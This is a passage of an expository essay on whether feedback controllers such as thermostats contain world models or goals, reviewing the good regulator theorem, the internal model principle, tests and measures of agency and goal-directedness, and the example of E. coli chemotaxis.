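In their setting, the system is in some state s, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

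H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum entropy has exactly one action for each state of the system, so there is a mapping h from the states S to the actions R.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could then shift some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. This would make the outcomes less spread out, so their entropy wasn't at its minimum. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one and drop the rest.

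Suppose that half of all days are at 0 °C and half at −10 °C, and that the heater can supply 2, 4 or 6 kW. Supplying 4 kW on the milder days and 6 kW on the colder ones keeps the house at 20 °C every day, so the entropy is zero. If the setting on colder days were instead chosen at random, with equal odds of 4 and 6 kW, the house would sometimes be at 10 °C and the entropy would rise. The best regulator has one setting for each kind of day, and the theorem uses "model" to mean only this correspondence.

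This is a very weak sense of "model". Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator always holds the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. Its action is a function of the hole's position, because a constant function is still a function, but it doesn't model that position in any interesting sense.

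The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Their proof assumes the regulator can respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer that state from incomplete evidence. The theorem measures good regulation by low entropy, which requires a consistent outcome but not the desired one. By this measure, keeping the house at a constant 10 °C, by supplying 2 kW on the milder days and 4 kW on the colder ones, is as good as keeping it at the target temperature.

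Conant and Ashby called regulation by error, which is how a thermostat works, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat when its blood cools, but they describe this as a reserve. Normally the cow's skin senses cold air and its body responds before the blood cools. They were writing mainly about this more advanced kind of regulation, but they believed that much of their argument also held for regulation by error.

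### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. By his account, they proved that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness behaves identically to one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then acts on that state alone, even though the real regulator need not reconstruct anything.

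Wentworth then gives four conditions that would together force a regulator to contain a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in at least two stages, so that it has to store something from the first. Its storage must be constrained, so that it keeps no more than it needs. The later information must be able to determine which of many different problems the regulator has to solve.

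The result depends mostly on the last condition. For example, a gardener might read a weather report in the morning and decide in the evening whether to cover her plants. Covering them costs £10 and a frost would cost £50, so she should cover them if the probability of frost is above 20 per cent. If this is the only decision she will ever face, she need only remember "cover" or "don't cover", and she can remember the same thing whether the chance of frost is 30 or 90 per cent. But if she learns only in the evening what covering will cost, and it could be anything up to £50, the threshold could be any probability, so she has to remember the probability of frost itself.

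Wentworth proves the general version. If the regulator may face sufficiently varied problems, it must store different memories for any two reports that imply different probabilities for the system's states. If it also stores no more than it needs, it must store the same memory for reports that imply the same probabilities. Its memory then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence, which is a much more substantial kind of model.

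A thermostat meets almost none of these conditions. It always has the same problem to solve, and it gets the reading it needs at the moment it acts. Even an integral controller, which stores some information, uses it for only one purpose.

### Why an integrator counts as a model

Control theory has its own version of the idea, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. The LessWrong explainer *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual statement, that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but notes that every word of it needs qualification.

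Thobani sets out a later and more general version by Wonham. An outside system produces the disturbances, a controller responds to them, and the theorem makes four assumptions:

- The states of the controller and of the thing it controls depend only on the state of the outside system.
- One could work out how the outside system started from the full sequence of the controller's states.
- Regulation is perfect, at least in the long run.
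- The controller receives information only through the error, so while there is no error it runs on its own.

It follows that the controller's states match those of the outside system one to one, and change in step with them.

The integral controller in the house shows why. Once the error is zero, only the accumulated total keeps the heater running, so the total has to match what the weather demands:

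total = 0.4 × (20 − outdoor temperature)

The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but one could work out the outdoor temperature from its running total of the error. The total also follows the same rule as a steady outdoor temperature, because it stays constant while the error is zero. In this sense an integrator is a model of a constant disturbance.

To cancel a disturbance exactly, a controller needs a part that can generate the same pattern. A single integrator, which keeps a running total of the temperature error, can do this only for a constant disturbance. If the outside temperature falls by one degree an hour, the heater's power has to rise by 0.2 kW every hour, and the total can grow that fast only if the room stays 0.4 degrees too cold. A second integrator, which adds up the first one's total, removes this error if the loop remains stable. Cancelling a regular daily swing exactly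 requires a part that oscillates by itself with a 24-hour period.

The internal model principle does not apply to wall thermostats, because a proportional controller never reaches zero error and an on-off thermostat keeps responding to its sensor even while the room is within range. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle* objects that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The author largely accepts this, but replies that the assumptions are supposed to hold naturally whenever a controller works as intended.

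### Whether that is the kind of model that planning needs

Thobani argues that states match too easily for matching alone to make something a model. His first counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so the spring's length matches the height of the ground, and with suitable definitions all four assumptions hold. But the ground constantly pushes the spring into that state. One can't detach the spring and use it to predict how high the ground will be next.

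His second counterexample needs no continuing push. High and low waves alternate on a beach, and the first wave either throws a rock up the shore or drags it to the seabed. The rock then stays put and decays radioactively. One can work out the first wave from the rock's position and the number of waves since from its decay, which is enough to determine whether the present wave is high or low. A mapping from the waves to suitably grouped states of the rock therefore exists, but nothing uses it, and nobody could group the states correctly without first knowing what the waves were doing. Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that some agent can use to guide its actions.

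The integrator does better than the spring or the rock. If we freeze the error at zero, the heater stays at its present power, which is right as long as the weather doesn't change. The controller uses the stored total, which is detached from the weather in the short run. But the same total can occur in different weather. If an open window raises the heat loss to 0.25 kW per degree at 0 °C outside, the total settles at 10 degree-hours, as it would at −5 °C with the window shut. So the total tracks how much heat the house needs, not the weather itself.

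More importantly, an integrator can't make the predictions that planning requires. A planner has to predict what would happen at 2 kW and at 6 kW without trying either. The integrator's running total yields only one command and can't be used to predict the effects of others. An integrator therefore contains a model in the control theorist's sense but not a world model.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

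Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that covers every successful regulator, but they redefined having a model to mean that an observer can consistently interpret a device's states as beliefs. The work builds on attempts to make Dennett's intentional stance mathematically exact.

Virgo and colleagues begin with a "good set" of joint states, each combining a state of the device with a state of its surroundings. The observer chooses this set to define success. It could contain every joint state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C, or every one in which an animal's body is at a safe temperature. The device is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues call this subset a regulating set.

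A toy thermostat shows how beliefs arise from this. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 23 °C or above, and "neither" in between. The thermostat turns the heater on at "cold" and off at "hot", and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Starting from 20 °C with the heater on, the room warms to 23 °C, cools to 20 °C, and repeats the cycle. The room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C while the heater is on and at 21, 22 or 23 °C while it is off. These six combinations of heater state and temperature form a regulating set.

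An observer can now say that, whenever the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C. After a minute of heating, a reasoner with that belief would expect 21, 22 or 23 °C. If the sensor then read "hot", she would conclude that the room was at 23 °C. The thermostat switches off, and the observer now ascribes to it the belief "21, 22 or 23 °C". This is less precise than the sensor reading allows, but Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget information. The ascribed beliefs always follow from the earlier ones in this way, and they always imply that the goal is being met. The theorem is that a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it like this.

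The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set in another notation. To find what the device "believes" in a given state, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that the regulating set pairs with that state, and she finds no extra mechanism inside the device. Another observer could choose a different regulating set. The largest set for this thermostat includes every starting point from which the room stays between 19 and 25 °C. With that set, the belief is "19 to 24 °C" when the heater is on and "20 to 25 °C" when it is off. Neither observer is mistaken, because the device doesn't determine which set to use.

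Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer also decides where the device ends and its surroundings begin, and what goal to ascribe to it. But the observer can't ascribe just any beliefs to the device, because the dynamics that make an interpretation consistent are real and can be tested.

The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same belief, that the door is in one of the acceptable positions and will stay within them. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose states change in complicated ways as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers must begin by building a model.

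The beliefs ascribed to the toy thermostat don't allow for a stuck thermometer. Suppose the sensor jams at "cold". After a minute of heating, that report is impossible under the ascribed belief. The definition places no condition on what should follow an impossible report, and the thermostat stays in the same state. The observer must therefore keep saying that it believes the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C, even when the room is far hotter. A person would start to doubt the sensor, but the thermostat has no state that could represent this doubt.

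### Agents that can reach many goals

In a different theorem, the model doesn't depend on an observer's choices, but the theorem applies to far fewer systems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could become generally capable without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that it could, arguing that the world is its own best model.

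Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions in response. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals, n, is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

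They prove that one can then recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the limit is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is useless. It falls to about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501.

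The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a burner lights on 70 per cent of attempts, and we want to learn this from an agent that operates it. We could ask the agent to make ten attempts and get either at most k successes or more than k, with its first move committing it to one or the other. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 6 but "at most k" when k is 7, because seven or fewer successes are more likely than eight or more. We can infer from this switch that the probability is near 0.7. An agent that didn't in some way reflect this probability couldn't choose well across all such goals.

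Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumptions didn't hold. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem doesn't cover a thermostat. Someone can set the thermostat's goal by turning the dial, but the goal is always a single temperature. It can't follow an instruction to warm the room to 22 °C, let it cool to 18 °C and then warm it again unless a person turns the dial at each stage. Its failure rate on such goals is 100 per cent, and at that rate the formula gives no limit on the error. The theorem also requires full observation, whereas a thermostat senses only one temperature.

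The case closest to a thermostat in Richens and colleagues' paper is an agent that pursues only immediate results. They prove that such an agent can be optimal although its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Simple goals therefore don't require a model, even when the agent pursues them perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point informally. A driver can manage a journey between two places by memorising the turns, but learning the street map also lets her plan routes between places she has never connected before.

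The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's pattern of choices, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. They also leave open what an agent must learn when it can't observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such cases.

### The set point as a prediction

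Some neuroscientists describe a thermostat as making predictions. In active inference, a theory that grew out of Karl Friston's free energy principle, a system acts to make its own predictions come true. On this reading, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will be at 20 °C, and the heater fulfils the prediction.

Steven Byrnes objects in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that describing a thermostat in terms of predictions makes a simple device harder to understand. He asks what would happen if two thermostats controlled one heater and it ran only when both called for heat, or when either did. We can answer quickly by thinking in terms of feedback. If both must call for heat, the warmer of the two spots stays near its setting, and if either is enough, the colder one does. It is much harder to get these answers by asking what the combined system predicts.

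Byrnes also distinguishes a thermostat from a computer that forecasts the weather. The computer produces a signal now that is meant to match another signal later. If we call what both devices do "prediction", we can no longer use the word to name the ability that the stuck thermostat lacks.

Byrnes says that one can want something without expecting it, and the house with the 5 kW heater, which stalls at 15 °C on the colder day, supports him. If the 20 °C set point were a forecast, it would be wrong all day, and a good forecaster would lower it. But a thermostat that lowered its set point to 15 °C would no longer be doing its job. Byrnes adds that correcting a forecast and correcting the world are different learning problems. After a wrong forecast, the forecaster sees what the right answer was, but a failed action doesn't show which other action would have worked.

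*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects his critique, finding none of his arguments both valid and strong. The mathematical redescription of the thermostat may well be sound, but it doesn't enable the thermostat to detect a stuck thermometer.

### Agency as deliberation

If a world model and the comparison of actions add so much to simple feedback control, one might say that agency requires both. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) adopt this view in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* to ask whether a purely quantum system could be an agent. They require an agent to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility.

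In one example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Walking in the rain has a value of −5 to her, and walking in the dry has a value of +5. With an 80 per cent chance of rain, the expected value of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, so she should take the bus if its expected value is higher.

Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that other fields use the word "agent" more loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, for instance, counts a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", the lowest of five kinds. The next kind has a model but still follows only fixed rules, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it keeps track of where it has been. Agents that compare the results of their actions rank higher.

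The stricter definition suits a study of human-like choice, but it doesn't measure how well a system regulates. A heating controller could simulate the next six hours at each of three power settings, score the results for comfort and cost, and run the best one. On a modest reading of the definition, it would meet all three conditions. The integral controller, which meets none of them, might hold the room at 20 °C just as well in steady weather.

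## How to test from outside whether a system is steering

A feedback controller that works well makes its own effects hard to detect from records. Suppose the integral controller from the earlier arithmetic holds a house close to 20 °C all winter, while the outdoor temperature varies between 5 °C and −10 °C and the heater's power between 3 and 6 kW. Someone with only the daily records would find that fuel use rises as the weather gets colder, but that the indoor temperature correlates with neither. She might wrongly conclude that neither cold weather nor burning gas affects how warm a house is. The house would cool to the outdoor temperature if the gas ran out.

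In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "house-biologist" who notices that houses burn far less gas in summer and are slightly warmer, and wonders whether burning gas makes houses colder. In fact, the houses are warmer because they sit at the top of the thermostat's range in summer instead of the bottom. They think this kind of confusion is one reason medicine is so difficult, since bodies are full of thermostat-like processes.

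### Pushing on the quantity

William Powers, who proposed the hierarchy of feedback loops, turned this difficulty into the test for the controlled variable. An experimenter guesses which quantity a system controls, predicts how far a certain push would move it if nothing opposed the push, and then applies the push. If the quantity moves as far as she predicted, the system isn't controlling it. If it moves much less, she looks for whatever is opposing the push, and then stops the system from sensing the quantity. If her guess was right, the same push should now have its full effect.

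Suppose she brings a 1 kW fan heater into the house. Without a thermostat, the house would eventually warm by 5 °C. With the proportional controller that supplies 1 kW per degree, it warms by only 0.8 °C. With the integral controller, it returns to 20 °C, and the main heater settles at 1 kW less than before. If she repeats the test with the sensor sealed in a flask at 20 °C, the controller registers no error and leaves the main heater's power unchanged, so the fan heater warms the house by the full 5 °C.

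Blocking the sensor matters because some things resist a push without controlling anything. A house with thick stone walls barely warms after an hour with a fan heater, but it has no sensor to block.

The test can also show which of two similar quantities a system controls. If a candle keeps the thermostat's sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room, the integral controller brings the sensor back to 20 °C and lets the room fall to 17 °C. The candle has no lasting effect on the sensor's temperature, so the sensor's temperature is the controlled variable.

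A test can miss a working controller if it pushes the system in a direction the controller can't fully counteract. When it is 18 °C outside, the main heater supplies only 0.4 kW. If a 1 kW fan heater is added, the thermostat can't offset it by turning the main heater off, so the house warms to 23 °C. Opening a window on a cold day would have revealed the controller.

A system that passes the test is steering in the weak sense, but the test doesn't show whether it has a world model or a preference. The system doing the steering may also include more than the experimenter thinks. For example, a plain heater passes if an attentive householder turns it on and off to keep the room at a steady temperature, but it fails when the householder is out.

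### Agent or device?

Experimenters can't always disturb a system, and they may not know what to disturb. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out how to judge whether a system is steering from recorded behaviour alone. They turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it.

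Each kind of explanation starts with a probability of one half. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each term on the right averages over many possible goals or rules. In the general version, a rule or goal that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. This simplicity prior greatly weakens Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because a goal that lists every twitch takes about as many bits to describe as the twitches do.

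Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it was heading for one of the balloons, with some proportion of wrong moves. They gave the four goals equal weight and did not count bits. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation gave to the path. Lower values mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds between the explanations by a factor of about 2.7.

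| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

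For the straight path, the odds favour an agent by more than 900 to 1. An inefficient route still counts as pursuing a goal if the balloon is hard enough to reach by accident. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only if the calculation allows for such switches. Otherwise, its score as an agent is 92.1, and the device explanation is favoured.

The result for the triangle that turns at walls is weaker than it looks, because the test considered only the four balloons as possible goals, and the triangle's goal could be to avoid walls. The result for the random path also means little, because neither explanation predicts that path well.

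Orseau and colleagues did not run the calculation on a thermostat, but they place it on the "knife edge". It can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the evidence can't favour either, however long one watches. The result depends entirely on their initial weights. If one description is a single bit shorter, the odds are 2 to 1 in its favour and stay there.

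The elaborate thermostat with a camera, a heat pump and a motorised window would probably be classed as an agent, because each new sensor or heater makes its list of rules longer, while the goal "keep the room at 20 °C" stays the same length. But a system can be classed as an agent without planning ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that plays well without looking ahead. Its rule takes a huge list of numbers to write down, which is far longer than a description of its goal, winning at Go.

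Choosing the weights involves judgement. The agent explanation isn't penalised for the computation needed to find the best action, whereas the device explanation is penalised for describing its rule. Orseau and colleagues warn that nearly everything might look like an agent under a prior that also penalises computing time. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for describing a goal. This correction hardly matters for AlphaGo, but it could easily determine whether a thermostat is classed as an agent or a device.

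### If the actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that what a system actually does is not enough evidence that it is steering. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could. The paper adds that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing its goal can't be much shorter than describing what it does.

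One proposed test is whether a system would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe fails this test, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75 per cent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese in 70 per cent of trials, and choosing left in 30 per cent. If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts choosing left has adapted its policy, so it counts as an agent.

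The experimenters can also find out what the mouse is after. If they make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. (Psychologists use a related test on animals, in which they change how much the outcome is worth.)

Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder still. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it is not an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

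The thermostat can pass Powers's test because "heat when cold" is still the right rule when a fan heater or a cold night changes the temperature. It can fail this test because reversing the heater makes that rule wrong. A milder change to the heater would not reveal the failure, because the same rule would still work. If an engineer replaced the 8 kW heater with a 4 kW one on a day when the house needs 3 kW, the thermostat would follow the same policy and run the heater for three-quarters of the time instead of three-eighths.

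Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about most systems that learn by reinforcement. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. On this view, saying that a thermostat has no goal of its own means that its designers did all the adapting. A system can still pass the test without foresight. The controller described earlier, which keeps using whichever of three heaters has warmed the room, would pass by itself if it went on learning, because it would switch heaters if the one it was using began to cool the room.

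Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly, but only under demanding conditions. The experimenter must be able to change how each variable responds to the others, and the agents must learn of the changes and respond in the best possible way. The procedure can also go wrong when agents share a goal. In one of their examples, it identifies a person and a robot that helps her as a single agent.

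### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal.

The calculation starts from a utility function that represents the goal. For each level of success that a system could achieve, one finds the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, this gives each action a probability proportional to

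exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. One then picks the β that best predicts the real behaviour. The score for each decision is

average log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)

A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions.

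MacDermott and colleagues don't score a thermostat, but the calculation is easy. Suppose it decides once an hour whether to run the heater, and the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. If the goal is to bring the room closer to 20 °C, a working thermostat always takes the better action and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. That is the highest score possible with two actions. The maximum rises with the number of actions, so a chess player with 30 legal moves could score up to 3.4 on a single move.

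If the thermostat's sensor sticks at "cold", the heater runs all the time. This is the right action in only half the hours, so the score for the goal of 20 °C falls to zero. But the score for the goal of making the room as hot as possible is now 0.69, because the behaviour fits that goal perfectly. Nobody gave the thermostat this goal, and no part of it has a set point to match. A high score therefore shows that a goal fits the behaviour, but not that the mechanism contains the goal.

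The worst possible behaviour also scores as high as the best. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone reversing the heater. The thermostat then moves the room away from 20 °C every time but still scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such cases could get a negative score. The thermostat's score would then drop from 0.69 to −0.69 after the reversal, whereas a system that adapted would get back to 0.69.

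They tested the measure in a small simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the enlarged goal fell, because more ways of behaving would succeed, so success was weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, a house that stays between 5 °C and 35 °C gives little evidence that anything is regulating it. When they searched over possible goals instead of assuming the enlarged one, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its path better.

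The choice of variables can make the score meaningless. Any system with a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from the goal. But if the observer leaves out the variable that the system controls, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal.

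### Five expectations

People who write about goals in AI tend to expect five things of a goal-directed system, and a thermostat meets them unevenly.

Some researchers expect a goal to be more than just any utility function. A thermostat fits this expectation well, because anyone can read its set point off the dial before seeing how the device behaves.

They also expect a goal to explain a system's behaviour better than its mechanism does. For a thermostat, the two explain it about equally well, though only someone who knows the mechanism can predict what the thermostat will do if its sensor sticks.

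A goal-directed system should keep pursuing its goal when circumstances change. An integral controller copes with changes in the weather and open windows, but not with a reversed heater or a stuck thermometer.

Many writers on AI safety also expect such a system to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, which a thermostat doesn't do at all. They expect this because the dangers that concern them mostly come from systems that plan far ahead. Dennett and most psychologists don't require it. A thermostat's inability to plan is a good reason not to fear it, but it is weak evidence that the thermostat isn't steering.

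The last expectation, about competence, is that a more goal-directed system should pursue its goal more efficiently, though it need not be able to reach the goal in difficult conditions. A thermostat whose heater is too weak can therefore still have a goal of 20 °C. Oddly, an integral controller would count as more goal-directed than an on-off thermostat because it holds 20 °C more closely, even though it looks no further ahead.

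### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Before applying any of these tests, someone has to decide what counts as the system, which variables to record and which goals to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such decisions, which together they call a reference frame. They adapt the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for an agent into four, and argue that each one depends on a choice:

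- *A boundary.* One can draw the line around the device on the wall or include the furnace.
- *Being the source of its actions.* As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, changing the variables in a causal model can make an agent appear or disappear.
- *A goal.* One can say that a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 °C has the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
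- *Adapting to its inputs.* A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if "heat when cold" counts as one fixed rule.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. A room that starts at 12 °C and one that starts at 17 °C both end up at 20 °C, so their final temperature doesn't show where they began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting point can't vanish. It must have passed to something outside what the observer calls the system. In a heated house, some of it shows up on the gas meter, because the colder room needed more gas. An observer who ignored the furnace could say that the room itself seeks 20 °C.

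Samengo holds that an observer can ascribe a goal wherever many starting states lead to few final ones. That criterion is too broad, since it would give a goal to an unheated house. But Samengo adds that some ascriptions predict better than others. In her example, a gas fills two chambers, and a tiny demon at the door between them lets molecules pass in only one direction. If we ignore the demon, we can describe the gas as having the goal of shrinking into one chamber. If the demon periodically stops working, that description starts to give wrong predictions.

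Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and direct much of their criticism at MacDermott and colleagues. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is then equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes.

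These examples are only a minor problem for the score if it measures evidence that a system wants an outcome. A mouse whose movements make no difference to the outcome correctly gets zero, because an observer can't tell from them whether it wants that outcome. As with Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the observer has to change the situation to find out, for example by putting some cheese in the grid.

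Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these, as the candle separates the sensor's temperature from the room's. But one can always describe the goal more finely, and no finite set of experiments excludes every alternative. Most scientific claims have the same limitation, so it gives us no special reason to give up on goals, though it is a reason to state which alternatives a test has excluded.

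They raise a practical problem with predicting several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese and each reacts to the other, predicting either mouse requires a model of what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

Looking inside the system doesn't always settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. But the classifier may only have failed to extract the information from the weights, since running each network on examples from both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

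A measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on who measures it, but physicists can convert one observer's figure into another's. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rules yet. They leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work, and suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict. By that standard, the working thermostat is easy to tell from the broken one, because only the working one responds when someone turns the dial.

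Two observers may disagree about whether the agent is the thermostat, the whole heating system, or the heating system together with its designers, but they can still agree on how far a 1 kW fan heater will warm the rooms.

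## Feedback control in bacteria and nematodes

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. While they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, almost random direction. The cell can change only how long it runs before the next tumble, not which direction it takes afterwards, yet a population of these cells will gather around a source of sugar or amino acids.

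### Climbing a gradient without aiming

The bacteria move toward an attractant by tumbling less often while its concentration around them is rising. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second and half its runs go up the gradient. If the upward runs last 1.2 seconds and the downward runs 1 second, the cell gains 4 micrometres with each pair of runs, or nearly 2 micrometres a second. Biologists call this movement a biased random walk.

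The cell detects a rise in attractant by comparing the current concentration with the recent one. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 by rapidly mixing bacteria into a solution with more attractant. The mixture had no gradient, so both ends of each cell were at the same concentration. The cells still swam smoothly for a while, as if moving up a gradient. A sudden drop in concentration made them tumble.

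A cell can keep making this comparison only if it adapts to the concentration around it. *Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* explains that this adaptation also lets a cell detect small changes. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, *E. coli* responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

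### How the receptors return to their set point

Receptors on the cell's surface control a signalling enzyme, and the cell tumbles more when the enzyme is more active. An attractant lowers the enzyme's activity. The cell then gradually attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which raises the activity back to its old level even though the attractant is still there.

Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler explained in 1997 how a cell could do this without any fine tuning. In a simplified version of their model, one enzyme adds tags at a fixed rate R. Another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate B × A, where A is the activity. The number of tags, M, then follows the rule

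rate of change of M = R − B × A

so it stops changing only when A equals R/B. This is integral action, as in the heated house, with the tags as the running total of the error. No part of the cell stores the number R/B, which is simply the activity at which the two enzymes keep pace with each other.

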